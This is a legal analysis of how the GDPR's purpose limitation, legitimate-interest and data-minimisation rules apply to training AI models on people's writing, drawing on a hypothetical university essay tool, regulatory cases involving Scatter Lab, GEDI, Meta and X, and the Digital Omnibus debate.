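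When a university uses an outside provider only to help with marking, the students' text is still being used for its original purpose. Training the provider's own products on that text is a new purpose, and the link between the two purposes, the context in which the text was collected and the consequences for students all count against treating this as compatible with marking.

For next year's essays, the university can avoid the compatibility test by naming training the feedback tool as a purpose before it collects them. Training is then one of the original purposes, though it still needs a legal basis.

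### Private chats and newspaper archives

A Korean case shows how reuse can fail because of the context in which the text was collected. The company Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, to which people uploaded their private chats from the messaging service KakaoTalk to learn how a partner or friend felt about them. In December 2020 it launched Iruda, a chatbot it had built from those chats, with the persona of a 20-year-old woman.

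In April 2021, Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to train the model for its chatbot, Iruda, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. Iruda's replies came from a database of roughly 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so a stranger could receive one of their private sentences word for word.

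Scatter Lab pointed out that the apps' privacy policies had mentioned "new service development", and that users had agreed to the policies by logging in. The Commission did not accept this as consent, and considered that people who wanted their relationship analysed could not have expected their messages to be used to develop a chatbot. It imposed penalties of about 103 million won (some $93,000 at the time) for this and other violations. Korean law differs from the GDPR in its details, so the decision is only a comparison, but its reasoning about expectations would fit Article 6(4) well. The users' chat partners had an even stronger complaint, because many of them had never used the apps.

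In November 2024, the Italian data protection authority formally warned the publisher GEDI that it could breach the GDPR if it disclosed the personal data in its archive for AI training. GEDI, whose newspapers then included *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, had signed an agreement that September to supply editorial content to OpenAI. The authority noted that a newspaper archive holds the stories of millions of people, some of them extremely sensitive, and that a publisher cannot simply license them to a third party to train AI. GEDI replied that the agreement did not involve selling personal data and that the project had not yet started. The warning concerned planned processing and carried no fine.

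GEDI's journalists had collected the information to report the news. Training a chatbot is a different purpose, and someone named in a 1998 court report has no relationship with OpenAI. But in its announcement the authority concentrated on other faults: GEDI's impact assessment did not adequately explain the legal basis for passing on the data, the people concerned had not received enough information, and GEDI could not guarantee their right to object. The warning therefore gives little guidance on what counts as a compatible purpose. It does show that a publisher cannot assume it may license the personal data in an archive just because it holds the archive lawfully.

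### The presumption in favour of research

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics, or for archiving in the public interest is not considered incompatible with the original purpose, provided that it follows Article 89(1), which requires safeguards for data subjects. The EDPB concludes in its April draft that a controller reusing data for research does not need to apply the Article 6(4) compatibility test.

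This makes it important to decide what research is. Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded research. The EDPB adds that the term may not be stretched beyond its common meaning and proposes six factors:

- The work follows a methodical and systematic approach, with a hypothesis or at least a stated objective.
- It adheres to the ethical standards of its field.
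- Its results are verifiable, open to criticism and shared with others, normally after peer review.
- Qualified researchers carry it out or supervise it, and they are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish.
- It aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves commercial interests.
- It has the potential to contribute new knowledge or to apply existing knowledge in new ways.

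A project that meets all six is presumed to be scientific research. One that meets fewer can still qualify, but the controller has to justify treating it as research.

One of the EDPB's examples closely resembles the university's feedback tool. A private institute collects public social media posts to study how people write in a certain dialect. It then wants to use the posts to develop an app that helps dialect speakers with spelling, and to use the app to study how their writing improves over time. The EDPB accepts the reuse as research, so the institute does not need to carry out a compatibility test, but it must still show that it has a legitimate interest.

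The app in that example is an instrument for a study. The university could do something similar by designing a proper experiment on whether automated feedback improves students' essays, with a research plan, an ethics review and published results. If it only wants a tool that saves lecturers time, calling the project research would not help. The EDPB also requires the full test when a controller wants to use data collected for research for something else. It would be odd if the university could avoid that requirement by marking the essays first, calling the next step a study and then turning the results into an everyday service.

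The presumption also leaves other obligations in place. A controller would still need an exception under Article 9 to process Anna's essay, and the EDPB says controllers must check whether any exception they relied on earlier also suits the research.

If the university passes the essays to another controller for that controller's own scientific research, neither side needs to run the compatibility test. If it instead publishes them for research, anyone can download them, including an advertiser or a company building a recruitment tool, and the university could not claim that everyone who did so was doing research. The EDPB also rejects storing data for "generic" research without at least naming the research area, and considers that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as political science on public figures, or with consent.

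The draft contains a better model for the university, in which a public agency holds school data that includes teachers' and nurses' notes on pupils' behaviour and wellbeing. Qualified researchers apply with a research plan, work on pseudonymised data in a secure remote environment, and can take away only aggregated results. Sensitive data also requires ethics approval. The EDPB treats running such a database as research in its own right.

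### Can a company's model training count as research?

A commercial project can count as scientific research, since the EDPB does not exclude companies or profit. Its draft describes a fictional start-up, GSPM AI, that studies bias in generative AI with a university faculty. The two submit to an ethics review, win a grant that requires established scientific methods, and publish a peer-reviewed paper. The project is research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyses its online customers to plan its marketing. Its own marketing staff do the work and no one outside sees the results. The EDPB finds that this analysis meets none of its six factors for scientific research.

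Training a commercial language model falls between these examples. Developers can fairly say that the work is systematic, that qualified researchers do much of it and that it regularly produces new knowledge. But if a company keeps its training data and methods secret, outsiders can verify little, and if it chooses its data and targets to suit a product launch, its researchers are not very independent. Under the draft, training the company's main chatbot probably would not qualify unless the company published far more about it than competition usually allows, though a separate study of how models learn rare languages, for example, could well qualify.

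Adamczuk (2026) objects in a consultation response, *EDPB Draft Guidelines comments*, that the six factors could become a kind of certification and shut out legitimate industrial development, AI research and citizen science. The draft already allows research that lacks some of the factors, but the objection still has some force in practice because the controller carries the burden of proof and a cautious legal department may read the list as requirements.

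### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of research

The Commission's proposal would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that the definition covers "any research which can also support innovation", including technological development and demonstration. The research must contribute to knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim to benefit society and follow ethical standards, and it may also serve a commercial interest. The Commission also wanted Article 5(1)(b) to treat reuse for research as compatible regardless of Article 6(4). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed the research changes but recommended a clearer definition.

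The member states first removed the definition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this and several other changes. The February draft, which the Council of the EU circulated to the national delegations, instead had a recital under which research status would depend on objective characteristics of the work and could not rest solely on the controller's declaration. After the EDPB issued its April guidelines, the Council presidency proposed a new definition based on similar principles, including independence, a systematic method and verifiable results. According to a Council paper, the presidency also restored the wording that no separate compatibility test is necessary.

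The governments' October position still appears to include some form of definition. In late November, the *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* from Science Europe, which represents research funders and research organisations, welcomed the progress in that text. It asked for changes so that basic research, exploratory research and attempts to reproduce earlier results are clearly covered.

Parliament is further from agreement. According to Wyber, its two lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, left the Commission's definition largely intact in their joint draft of June 2026, then tabled opposing versions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Kaljurand's is limited to autonomous work in the public interest and omits the sentence on commercial interests. Several other amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be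 scientific research if the general conditions are met, while some from the far left and the far right would exclude it. Others would delete the definition on the ground that it weakens data protection. Wyber, who writes from the perspective of libraries and universities, replies that without a definition, regulators and courts would have to keep deciding case by case what counts as scientific research.

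The dispute over the definition of research matters more than the new wording on compatibility. The EDPB already reads the GDPR as exempting research from the Article 6(4) test, so the new wording would mostly confirm existing practice. A definition that included commercial model training would let developers reuse text from many sources without checking whether the new use is compatible with the original one, although they would still need a legal basis and safeguards.

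### Is "training a general-purpose model" a specific purpose?

A developer that collects text directly for training has no earlier purpose that the training must be compatible with. It must still specify its purpose, which is difficult when the same model can draft a letter, translate a contract and write computer code.

The EDPB's July scraping draft has one paragraph on purpose limitation, which repeats the rule and refers readers to the Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In that opinion, the Board accepts that a developer may not know every later use when training begins, but it expects some of the context to be clear by then and tells authorities to ask for "a certain degree of detail". The developer might describe the type of model, what it is expected to do, whether it is for internal use or for sale, and whether its main use will be in research or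 commerce. The Board also notes that development and deployment can be separate processing activities, in which case each needs its own purpose.

The French authority, the CNIL, turned this approach into more practical advice in its recommendations of April 2024. If a system has a known use, the purpose of development follows from that use. If it is a general-purpose system, the developer must name both the type of system and its technically feasible capabilities. The CNIL considers "developing a generative AI model" too vague, but accepts developing a large language model that can answer questions, generate text, translate, summarise, correct and classify. It also encourages developers to state which foreseeable capabilities carry the most risk, which functions they have excluded by design and how they will distribute the model.

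This solution is workable, but it stretches the idea of a purpose. People can learn from a list of capabilities what a model can do, but very little about how anyone will use it. The ability to classify text is equally useful for sorting complaints about parcels and for identifying employees who sound disloyal. In *Digi*, the CJEU said that the compatibility factors balance the controller's need for flexibility against the need for predictability, and a person whose forum posts go into such a model can predict almost nothing about how it will be used.

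In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the greatest danger is the reuse of trained models, which data protection law largely does not cover. Purpose limitation applies to personal data. Once training has finished, the developer may claim that the model contains none, and can then sell it or put it to a new use. The model can still reveal things about people who were never in the training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry, for example, that an insurer or employer could take a model that researchers trained on patients' data to recognise psychiatric conditions and apply it to customers or job applicants. Even if the patients agreed to medical research, nobody asked the customers or applicants for consent. The two scholars therefore propose that a purpose fixed in advance should bind the model, including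 when it is sold or transferred.

Developers have a good reply on broad language skills, because a model learns grammar, facts and style from the whole corpus together, and no part of that learning is specific to contracts or love letters. If every use required its own model, developers would have to process the same personal data repeatedly. They can also argue that the harm arises when somebody uses the model on real people. The GDPR then applies to the new data, and the AI Act prohibits or regulates some of the most dangerous uses.

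The reply is much weaker for a model built to infer something about people. A tool that detects depression in essays has a narrow function, so its developer could easily name the permitted uses and write them into the licence. Relying on controls at the point of use also means relying on each later user to follow the law, when the developer is often the only party that could have kept the model from people who would misuse it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have the better argument about such models, but they are proposing new rules. Under existing law, purpose limitation still applies to a model that contains personal data. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to a model's operation if the developer can show that running it involves no personal data.

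The university can avoid most of this difficulty by stating its purpose precisely. "Training a tool that comments on structure and use of sources in history essays, for our own students" specifies the type of tool, its function and the setting. Anna would learn little from "Developing AI for education", just as the users of Science of Love learned little from "new service development".

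## Legitimate interest as the legal basis for training on people's writing

The controller needs a legal basis under Article 6 for a new use of text, even where that use is compatible with the old one. A company that collects text from the web can usually choose only between consent and legitimate interest, because it has no contract with the writers, no law obliges it to train a model, and the training isn't needed to protect anyone's life.

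### Why developers rarely ask for consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove that the person gave it. A developer who scrapes a gardening forum might find 2,000 posts by "rosehip72" but no address for her. The forum's owner may have one, but it is probably old, and the owner would need their own legal basis to pass it on. Even if she agreed, her consent would not cover the neighbour whose divorce she mentions in her posts, and she could withdraw it at any time.

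Asking for consent would work little better for a developer that had working email addresses for ten million writers. If 2% of them answered and half of those agreed, the developer could use the text of 100,000 people, and those who respond to such emails are not a representative sample of writers.

Platforms can ask their users for consent directly. Meta could do this on Facebook, but it prefers to let users object, and it gets far more text that way because most people never change a default setting. The GDPR allows this choice if the conditions for legitimate interest are met. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB confirms that no legal basis ranks above another and that the controller must choose the appropriate one.

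### Interest, necessity and balance

Article 6(1)(f) permits processing that meets three conditions: it pursues a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, it is necessary for that interest, and the interests or fundamental rights of the data subjects do not override that interest.

The legitimate interest itself is the easiest part of the test to satisfy. The EDPB says the interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative, and it gives the development of a conversational agent to assist users as an example. A company that keeps chat logs only because they might be useful for some future model would fail, because it has no present interest. In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate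 as long as it is not contrary to the law.

Processing is necessary only if it serves the interest and there is no less intrusive way of pursuing that interest. The EDPB tells authorities to look closely at how much personal data the developer uses and whether that amount is proportionate. Developers of large language models argue that fluency comes from the quantity and variety of text. That is a good argument for a large corpus, but it doesn't show that the corpus must contain any particular person's posts, or that the names in them help. Disputes over necessity therefore tend to focus on how developers filter the data.

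In the tennis case, the Court also observed that the association could have told its members in advance and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. A scraper can argue that it has nobody to ask, but that argument isn't open to the university, which has the email address of every current student.

The last part is the balancing test, in which the controller weighs its interest against the effects on the people concerned. Those effects depend on the nature of the data, the context and the possible further consequences, and they can be positive, for instance if the model helps the same people. If the negative effects outweigh the controller's interest, it can add mitigating measures and weigh again. The EDPB says these measures must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so encrypting servers or publishing a privacy notice doesn't count.

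There is no formula for weighing these interests, and the CJEU has been sceptical of at least one similar argument. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, it doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of Facebook users whose activity on other sites Meta had tracked, because the tracking was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

### Which basis the university could use

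Under Article 6(1), public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks. If building a feedback tool is part of a public university's teaching, the university would instead need a public-interest task laid down in EU or national law, and would have to show that using the essays is necessary for that task.

A private college can rely on legitimate interest. It has a real, clear interest in giving students faster feedback. To show necessity, it would have to explain why it did not ask for consent and why a few hundred essays from volunteers would not be enough. It could reasonably argue that students can hardly consent freely while the college is still marking their work, though this no longer applies once the marks are final. The balance then looks reasonable for conventional essays used in a tool that stays in the department, but poor for Anna's.

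An outside provider that wants the essays for its own products needs its own legal basis, and the students have no relationship with it. Publishing the essays is the hardest of the three proposals to justify. It is not necessary if researchers could do the same work through controlled access.

### What writers can reasonably expect

Much of the balancing test depends on what people could reasonably expect. Recital 47 of the GDPR links these expectations to the time and context in which the data was collected. The EDPB's factors include whether the text was public, whether the writer has any relationship with the controller, the source's privacy settings, and whether people know their data is online.

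A restaurant review on an open page is the easiest case for a developer relying on legitimate interest, because the writer wanted strangers to read it and knows that search engines will find it. But the writer may not expect a developer to train a model on it. Someone writing a review in 2026 is much more likely to expect this than someone who wrote one in 2016, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of a language model.

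Now suppose Anna's mother writes about her son's seizures in a closed group for 40 parents, where an administrator approves each member. She expects 39 other people to read the post. She vaguely knows that the platform stores it, but nothing in the group suggests that the platform will train a model on it. A "closed" group with 80,000 members that admits anyone who clicks a button is much closer to a public page, so the actual audience should count for more than the label.

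People expect the most privacy in a one-to-one chat. Scatter Lab's reuse of private KakaoTalk messages was found unlawful in Korea on much the same reasoning about expectations. EU law on electronic communications also protects the confidentiality of messages, often by requiring consent, so passing the GDPR's balancing test might not be enough. Expectations are less clear for a conversation with a chatbot, because the company is in a sense the other party. Users may well expect the company to keep the conversation for a while, and some will expect it to use the conversation for training if the service plainly told them so.

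A message that a 15-year-old posted on a music forum in 1999 is the hardest case to judge. It was public from the start, but its writer could not have foreseen its use in training, may have forgotten that it exists, and will never see a notice sent to an email address that stopped working in 2003. The writer was also a child, and Article 6(1)(f) gives children's interests particular weight.

Recital 47 considers what people could reasonably expect when their data was collected. Facebook collected a 2012 post in 2012, when its author did not expect it to be used for AI training. A developer that scrapes a 1999 forum message today collects it today, when AI training is common knowledge. Read literally, the recital therefore oddly favours a developer with no connection to the author over the platform the author used. The EDPB partly corrects this by asking whether people know that their text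 is online at all.

A deeper difficulty is that expectations follow practice. If companies train on everything for long enough, everyone will expect it, and under a purely factual test that expectation would count in the companies' favour. The EDPB avoids this by treating notice as relevant but not enough on its own to make a use reasonably expected. The test therefore depends partly on what people are entitled to expect, and judges can easily differ on that.

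### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In its ruling of 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a lenient view of the sensitive data in Meta's training posts and also applied the three-part test. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on adult EU users' public Facebook and Instagram posts and comments, and on their conversations with its chatbot. It would not use private messages between friends and family.

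The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia raised the issue of sensitive data, and also argued that Meta had no valid legal basis and would breach the Digital Markets Act. That act bars the largest platforms from combining a user's personal data from different services without consent.

On legitimate interest, the court went through the three parts in order and found for Meta on each. Developing AI was a legitimate aim. Training undoubtedly required large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably and completely anonymise, and no milder method would work equally well. In the balance, the court drew on the EDPB's 2024 opinion and relied on several safeguards:

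- Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could also find.
- It had informed users in its apps and by other means.
- Users could keep their posts out by making them private or by objecting.
- The training data would not include identifiers such as a user's name, email address or postal address.

The court also noted that its view matched that of the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta in the EU and had decided not to intervene. Before that decision, the authority had obtained changes from Meta, which postponed the project in June 2024 at the authority's request and later improved its notices and objection form.

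The court held that putting fragments from Facebook and Instagram into one unstructured corpus is not "combining" data under the Digital Markets Act, because Meta would not link a person's posts on one service to the same person's posts on the other.

The court's reasoning is persuasive for a recent public post by an adult who saw the notice, but much weaker for older posts. The court accepted that people who posted before Meta first announced its plans in June 2024 had less reason to expect this use, but found that other factors outweighed this. Two of the safeguards, the notice and the possibility of objecting, are largely things the GDPR already requires, so under the EDPB's approach they should count for little. Meta did go further by accepting objections without asking for reasons. None of the options helped people who appear in other people's posts, such as a man whose ex-wife writes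 publicly about his drinking, because they can't set those posts to private.

No further appeal is possible in such summary proceedings, and the court did not refer any question to the CJEU. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by the Dutch foundation SOMI, but only because it considered the matter no longer urgent, so it did not rule on legitimate interest.

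### X, Grok and the Irish High Court

The Irish authority was tougher on X, formerly Twitter, which had used public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X began processing European users' posts for training on 7 May 2024 but only started to offer an opt-out ten weeks later, on 16 July, and some users got the setting even later.

In August 2024 the authority applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made that commitment permanent and the case ended. The same day, the authority asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models that the Cologne court later relied on.

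The court case produced an undertaking, which covered less than three months of posts and did not require X to withdraw Grok. The court therefore did not rule on whether legitimate interest could cover Grok's training. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into that question, examining whether X's use of public posts was lawful and transparent.

The two companies relied on the same legal basis and used similar kinds of text. The clearest difference is that Meta's users could object before training began.

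### Objecting before and after training

Article 21 gives people a right to object when a controller relies on legitimate interest or a public-interest task. They must give grounds relating to their "particular situation". The controller must then stop processing the data unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. The right is absolute only for direct marketing. Anna has good grounds because her essay describes her brother's illness. A student who merely dislikes AI has a weaker case, although the controller bears the burden of proof once the student has given grounds.

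If Anna objects before training starts, the university only has to take her essay out of the folder. If she objects a week after training ends, the program has already processed the 3,000 essays in batches of ten, adjusting the model's internal numbers 300 times in each pass. Her essay was in batch 12. The adjustment for batch 13 started from numbers that her essay had helped to set, and so did every adjustment after it. The university can't subtract her contribution because no part of the model contains only her contribution.

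The developer can still delete Anna's essay from the corpus, leave it out of the next version of the model and block some outputs. Retraining without the essay would give Anna what she asked for. That may be practical for a small tool, but it is a great deal to ask of a company that has spent months training a large model. Meta's users faced the same problem. Those who objected before 27 May 2025 kept their posts out of the first round of training, but later objections could only affect later training.

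The EDPB therefore suggests that developers leave a reasonable interval between collecting a dataset and using it, and let people opt out from the outset without giving reasons. Both measures are easy for a platform or a university to implement, but they are much less useful to the writer of the 1999 forum message, who doesn't know that anyone has collected it.

### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

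The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would have recognised the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the processing would still have had to be necessary and pass a balancing test, and controllers would have had to minimise data, be transparent and offer an unconditional right to object. The unconditional right would have been new. Anna could have objected without giving reasons, and the university could not have answered with compelling grounds.

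The member states' governments have changed their minds about this more than once.

| Date | Text | Where the rule on legitimate interest stood | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposal | Article 88c | Unconditional |
| April 2026 | Council draft | Deleted | Existing Article 21 |
| May 2026 | Council draft | Recital 33a only | Existing Article 21 |
| October 2026 | Council position | Article 88bis | Reference to Article 21 |

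The April draft removed the article. The presidency explained why in a note that the Council of the EU circulated to the other governments. It argued that data protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI, so the article would add no legal certainty. It shared the concern that a rule for one technology does not belong in a technology-neutral law, and thought that singling out one legal basis would blur the controller's responsibility to choose the right one. It also argued that an unconditional right to object might be hard to implement because of how AI models work.

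According to Agence Europe (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had favoured the provision in their joint opinion of February 2026, as long as it came with safeguards, so the governments went further than the regulators. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, overstated the change, because deleting the article would still have let developers rely on legitimate interest as they do now. The idea was also back in the draft about five weeks later.

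Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported on 22 May that the provision on legitimate interest had returned as a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no rule of its own. Under recital 33a, printed in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), processing to develop and deploy AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", where appropriate, unless another law explicitly requires consent or the data subject's interests prevail. For public authorities, the recital notes that a public-interest task may be the better basis. It also calls for measures "to protect against non-disclosure of residually retained data", though the drafters presumably meant protection against disclosure.

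In September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that the recital did not give businesses the certainty they needed and that national authorities might each interpret it differently. By then Ireland had taken over the Council presidency, and a leaked Irish draft turned the recital back into an article, now numbered 88bis. The governments approved a version of that article on 21 October.

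Cornelißen describes the provision's core as a statement that controllers may process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The Council also added that safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. If courts read it that way, the right would expand slightly, since Article 21(1) does not currently let people object to processing based on a contract, for example. It would still be the ordinary right to object, which requires the person to have grounds.

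### Would Article 88bis make AI training automatically lawful?

The privacy group noyb describes the October text as a "digital expropriation" under which anything companies do with personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. In its reading, a company's interest would prevail by default, even over people who were never its customers and for chats or posts from decades ago. Noyb also argues that the added references to Article 21 and to the general duty to take technical and organisational measures would change nothing, since both already apply.

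noyb is mostly right on the last point, but "automatically" overstates it. Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. Cornelißen concludes that the test remains in place, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* also reports that Article 6 would stay the legal basis, though it calls that basis rather shaky. Similarly, Recital 47 of the GDPR names direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, but the Dutch tennis association still had to justify selling its members' details for marketing.

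In the spring, the Council presidency took the opposite view, that the article merely restates the law. This fits the EDPB's opinion and the Cologne judgment. Yet the presidency itself gave a reason to doubt it in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, where it warned that a special rule for AI could create a separate regime and prejudge the balancing test in individual cases. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions on the September draft, makes the same point more forcefully. The unions fear a presumption that AI development is valuable to society, which would tilt the balance against students and teachers. They also note that the draft dropped the Commission's safeguards on minimisation, transparency and objection.

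This is the more convincing criticism. A judge weighing Anna's interests against a software company's may well give the company's more weight if the legislature has named them in an article of the GDPR. We can't know how much more until a court has ruled on it. But a legal basis does not replace the compatibility test, and a company that obtained essays for marking would still have to pass it. The unions therefore go too far when they claim that education companies could use school data far beyond its original purpose.

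Supporters of Article 88c see the present legal uncertainty as the main problem. Barczentewicz (2026) defends the article in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, written on behalf of the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank. He argues that the EDPB deliberately left the important questions open in its 2024 opinion, so developers depend on the discretion of each authority. The Commission had proposed a clearer legal basis for developers in exchange for an unconditional right to object for everyone else. In his view, the May draft removed both. He concedes that whether the rule appears in an article or a recital may matter less than the attitude of the authorities who apply it.

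Judged by the bargain he describes, the October version is flawed because it gives developers their article back without giving the public the unconditional right. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, favours a rule but criticises the Commission's drafting for the vague words "where appropriate", for leaving the "operation" of AI undefined and for omitting third parties' interests.

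Opinion among practitioners is hard to gauge, but 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services oppose letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent, according to *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026). Their view deserves some attention because they apply data protection rules in their work. But developers can already train without consent if they pass the three-part test, so opposition to the proposal may partly be opposition to the existing law.

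## Data minimisation in a training corpus

Even with a compatible purpose and a legal basis, the university could not copy everything it holds on its 3,000 essays into a training folder. The data minimisation principle allows only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. This rule seems to fit language models badly, since developers have improved them for years partly by training them on more text.

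### Adequate, relevant and necessary

Data is relevant if it has a real connection with the purpose of the processing. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Finck and Biega, 2021) describes an online shop that asks for a customer's full date of birth to recommend products. The date is irrelevant unless the recommendations depend on it, as astrological ones would. A student's bank details are also irrelevant to a tool that comments on history essays.

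Data must also be adequate, meaning good enough for the job. Finck and Biega point out that this sometimes means processing more data, because models often perform badly for groups that are rare in the training data. If the university left out every essay by students writing in a second language, its tool would probably give those students worse feedback.

The controller has to identify the minimum amount of personal data necessary for the purpose, and processing more than that breaches the rule. The GDPR is somewhat stricter than the 1995 directive, which only required that data not be "excessive". If less data or anonymous data would give the same result, the extra personal data is unlikely to count as necessary.

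Data minimisation applies to the kind of data as well as the amount. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a European Parliament study suggesting that minimisation may sometimes mean reducing the "personality" of data, which is how easily anyone can connect it to individuals, rather than its amount. This is often the more useful approach for prose, because a model can learn just as much about structure from an essay after the author's name is removed.

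Minimisation is separate from the principles of storage limitation and security. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that minimisation prohibits collecting as much data as possible in case it is useful one day. If the university stores the essays on an encrypted server with the students' home addresses and deletes everything in June, it has kept the data secure and not kept it too long, but it has still breached minimisation, because nobody needs an address to learn how to comment on an essay.

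### *Schrems v Meta*

The CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), usually called *Schrems v Meta*, applied the data minimisation principle to Facebook's advertising. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Meta targeted advertisements at him using data about his sexual orientation, which he had never mentioned on Facebook. Meta tracked his visits to other websites through cookies and similar tools. According to Out-Law's *EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media networks*, Meta replied that the processing was necessary for its contract with him, because targeted advertising pays for the free service.

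The Court held that data minimisation prevents a platform from targeting advertisements with all the data it has obtained about people, on or off the platform, with no limit on the data's age or type. It considered unlimited storage for advertising a disproportionate interference with users' rights, and also objected to using all the data regardless of its sensitivity. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CJEU rules that principle of minimization limits the personal data* notes that unlimited storage conflicts in particular with the storage limitation rules. A time limit can therefore matter both for how old the data is when the company collects it and for how long the company keeps it afterwards.

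Schrems had spoken about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere.

The Meta ruling concerns advertising, where a company builds a profile of each person. A language model needs no such profile, so a developer can fairly argue that its use of the data is less intrusive. But advertisers can also argue that more data makes their systems work better, and that did not make all of Meta's data necessary. A developer that takes every post from the past twenty years, whatever its subject, should expect to explain why the age and type of the posts don't matter for its purpose.

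### Does a better model need all the text?

One could argue that all available text is necessary for AI training, because the purpose of training is to build the best possible model and more text makes better models. On that argument, data minimisation would not limit what goes into a training corpus.

More text helps, but by less and less. In many experiments, a model's error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. Suppose the error is proportional to n^−0.1, where n is the number of texts. Doubling the corpus then cuts the error by about 7%, because 2^−0.1 is about 0.93. A developer with a billion posts would need another billion for the first 7% cut and two billion more for the next.

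*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use performance curves to decide when to stop collecting data. The controller collects data in stages, estimates the curve from the results so far, and stops once the predicted gain is too small. Someone still has to set that threshold. In an earlier study of recommender systems, Biega and colleagues (2020) found that removing data might not reduce performance much, but that the loss could be greater for some users than for others. Recommending products is a different task from writing prose, so these results show that it is possible to test how much data is enough, but they do not settle the question for language models.

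Developers also discard much text by choice. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, describes filtering most of the multilingual web text with a quality classifier and keeping only the highest-rated 10% of documents in each language. This contradicts the claim that a good model needs all available text. Such filtering does little for privacy, though, because a well-written account of a brother's epilepsy may get a high rating.

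The first premise also treats text and personal data as the same thing. The GDPR does not restrict how many sentences about pruning roses a developer collects. If the developer replaces the phone number at the end of a gardening post with a placeholder, the model can still learn from the rest of the post.

The second premise, that the purpose is the best possible model, has some support. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh et al., 2024) adopts a similar premise to define minimisation mathematically. It defines the purpose as optimal performance on a clearly defined measure, and minimisation as finding the smallest dataset that maintains this performance. Even on this generous reading, a controller has to remove data that does not contribute to performance.

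Finck and Biega show how hard data minimisation is to apply. Developers usually judge a system's quality by several measures, which can disagree and only approximate what the developers want. A search company, for example, might count clicks to estimate satisfaction. When Finck and Biega wrote, there were also no methods for working out which pieces of information about a person improve a service. They add that the amount of data a system needs depends on its algorithm, so a controller could choose an algorithm that needs a lot of data and then claim that the data is necessary.

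The purpose has to be specific, because an open-ended aim such as "the best possible feedback tool" can always justify collecting another essay. If the university instead wants a tool whose comments lecturers find useful at least seven times out of ten, it can check whether it has reached that target and, if so, stop collecting essays.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because data can be helpful without being necessary. According to the GDPR's recitals, a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The word "reasonably" allows the controller to consider cost, but data is not necessary just because it slightly improves a model.

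A more difficult objection is that no single text is ever necessary. The tool would be as good as before if the university removed Anna's essay, or any other one of the 3,000, but there would be no tool if it removed them all. The test therefore makes sense only for categories of data. The university can ask whether it needs essays in which students write about their own lives, essays from before 2020, or the names on any of the essays.

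A university with 3,000 essays can use a learning curve to help estimate how many its tool needs, a technique that Finck and Biega found in guidance from the British and Norwegian authorities. It trains the tool on 500 essays, then 1,000, then 2,000, and each time asks lecturers to rate the tool's comments on a separate set. If they find 60%, 70% and then 71% of the comments useful, training on the remaining 1,000 essays would be hard to justify. Starting small matters because a university that trained on all 3,000 first would already have processed the essays it turned out not to need.

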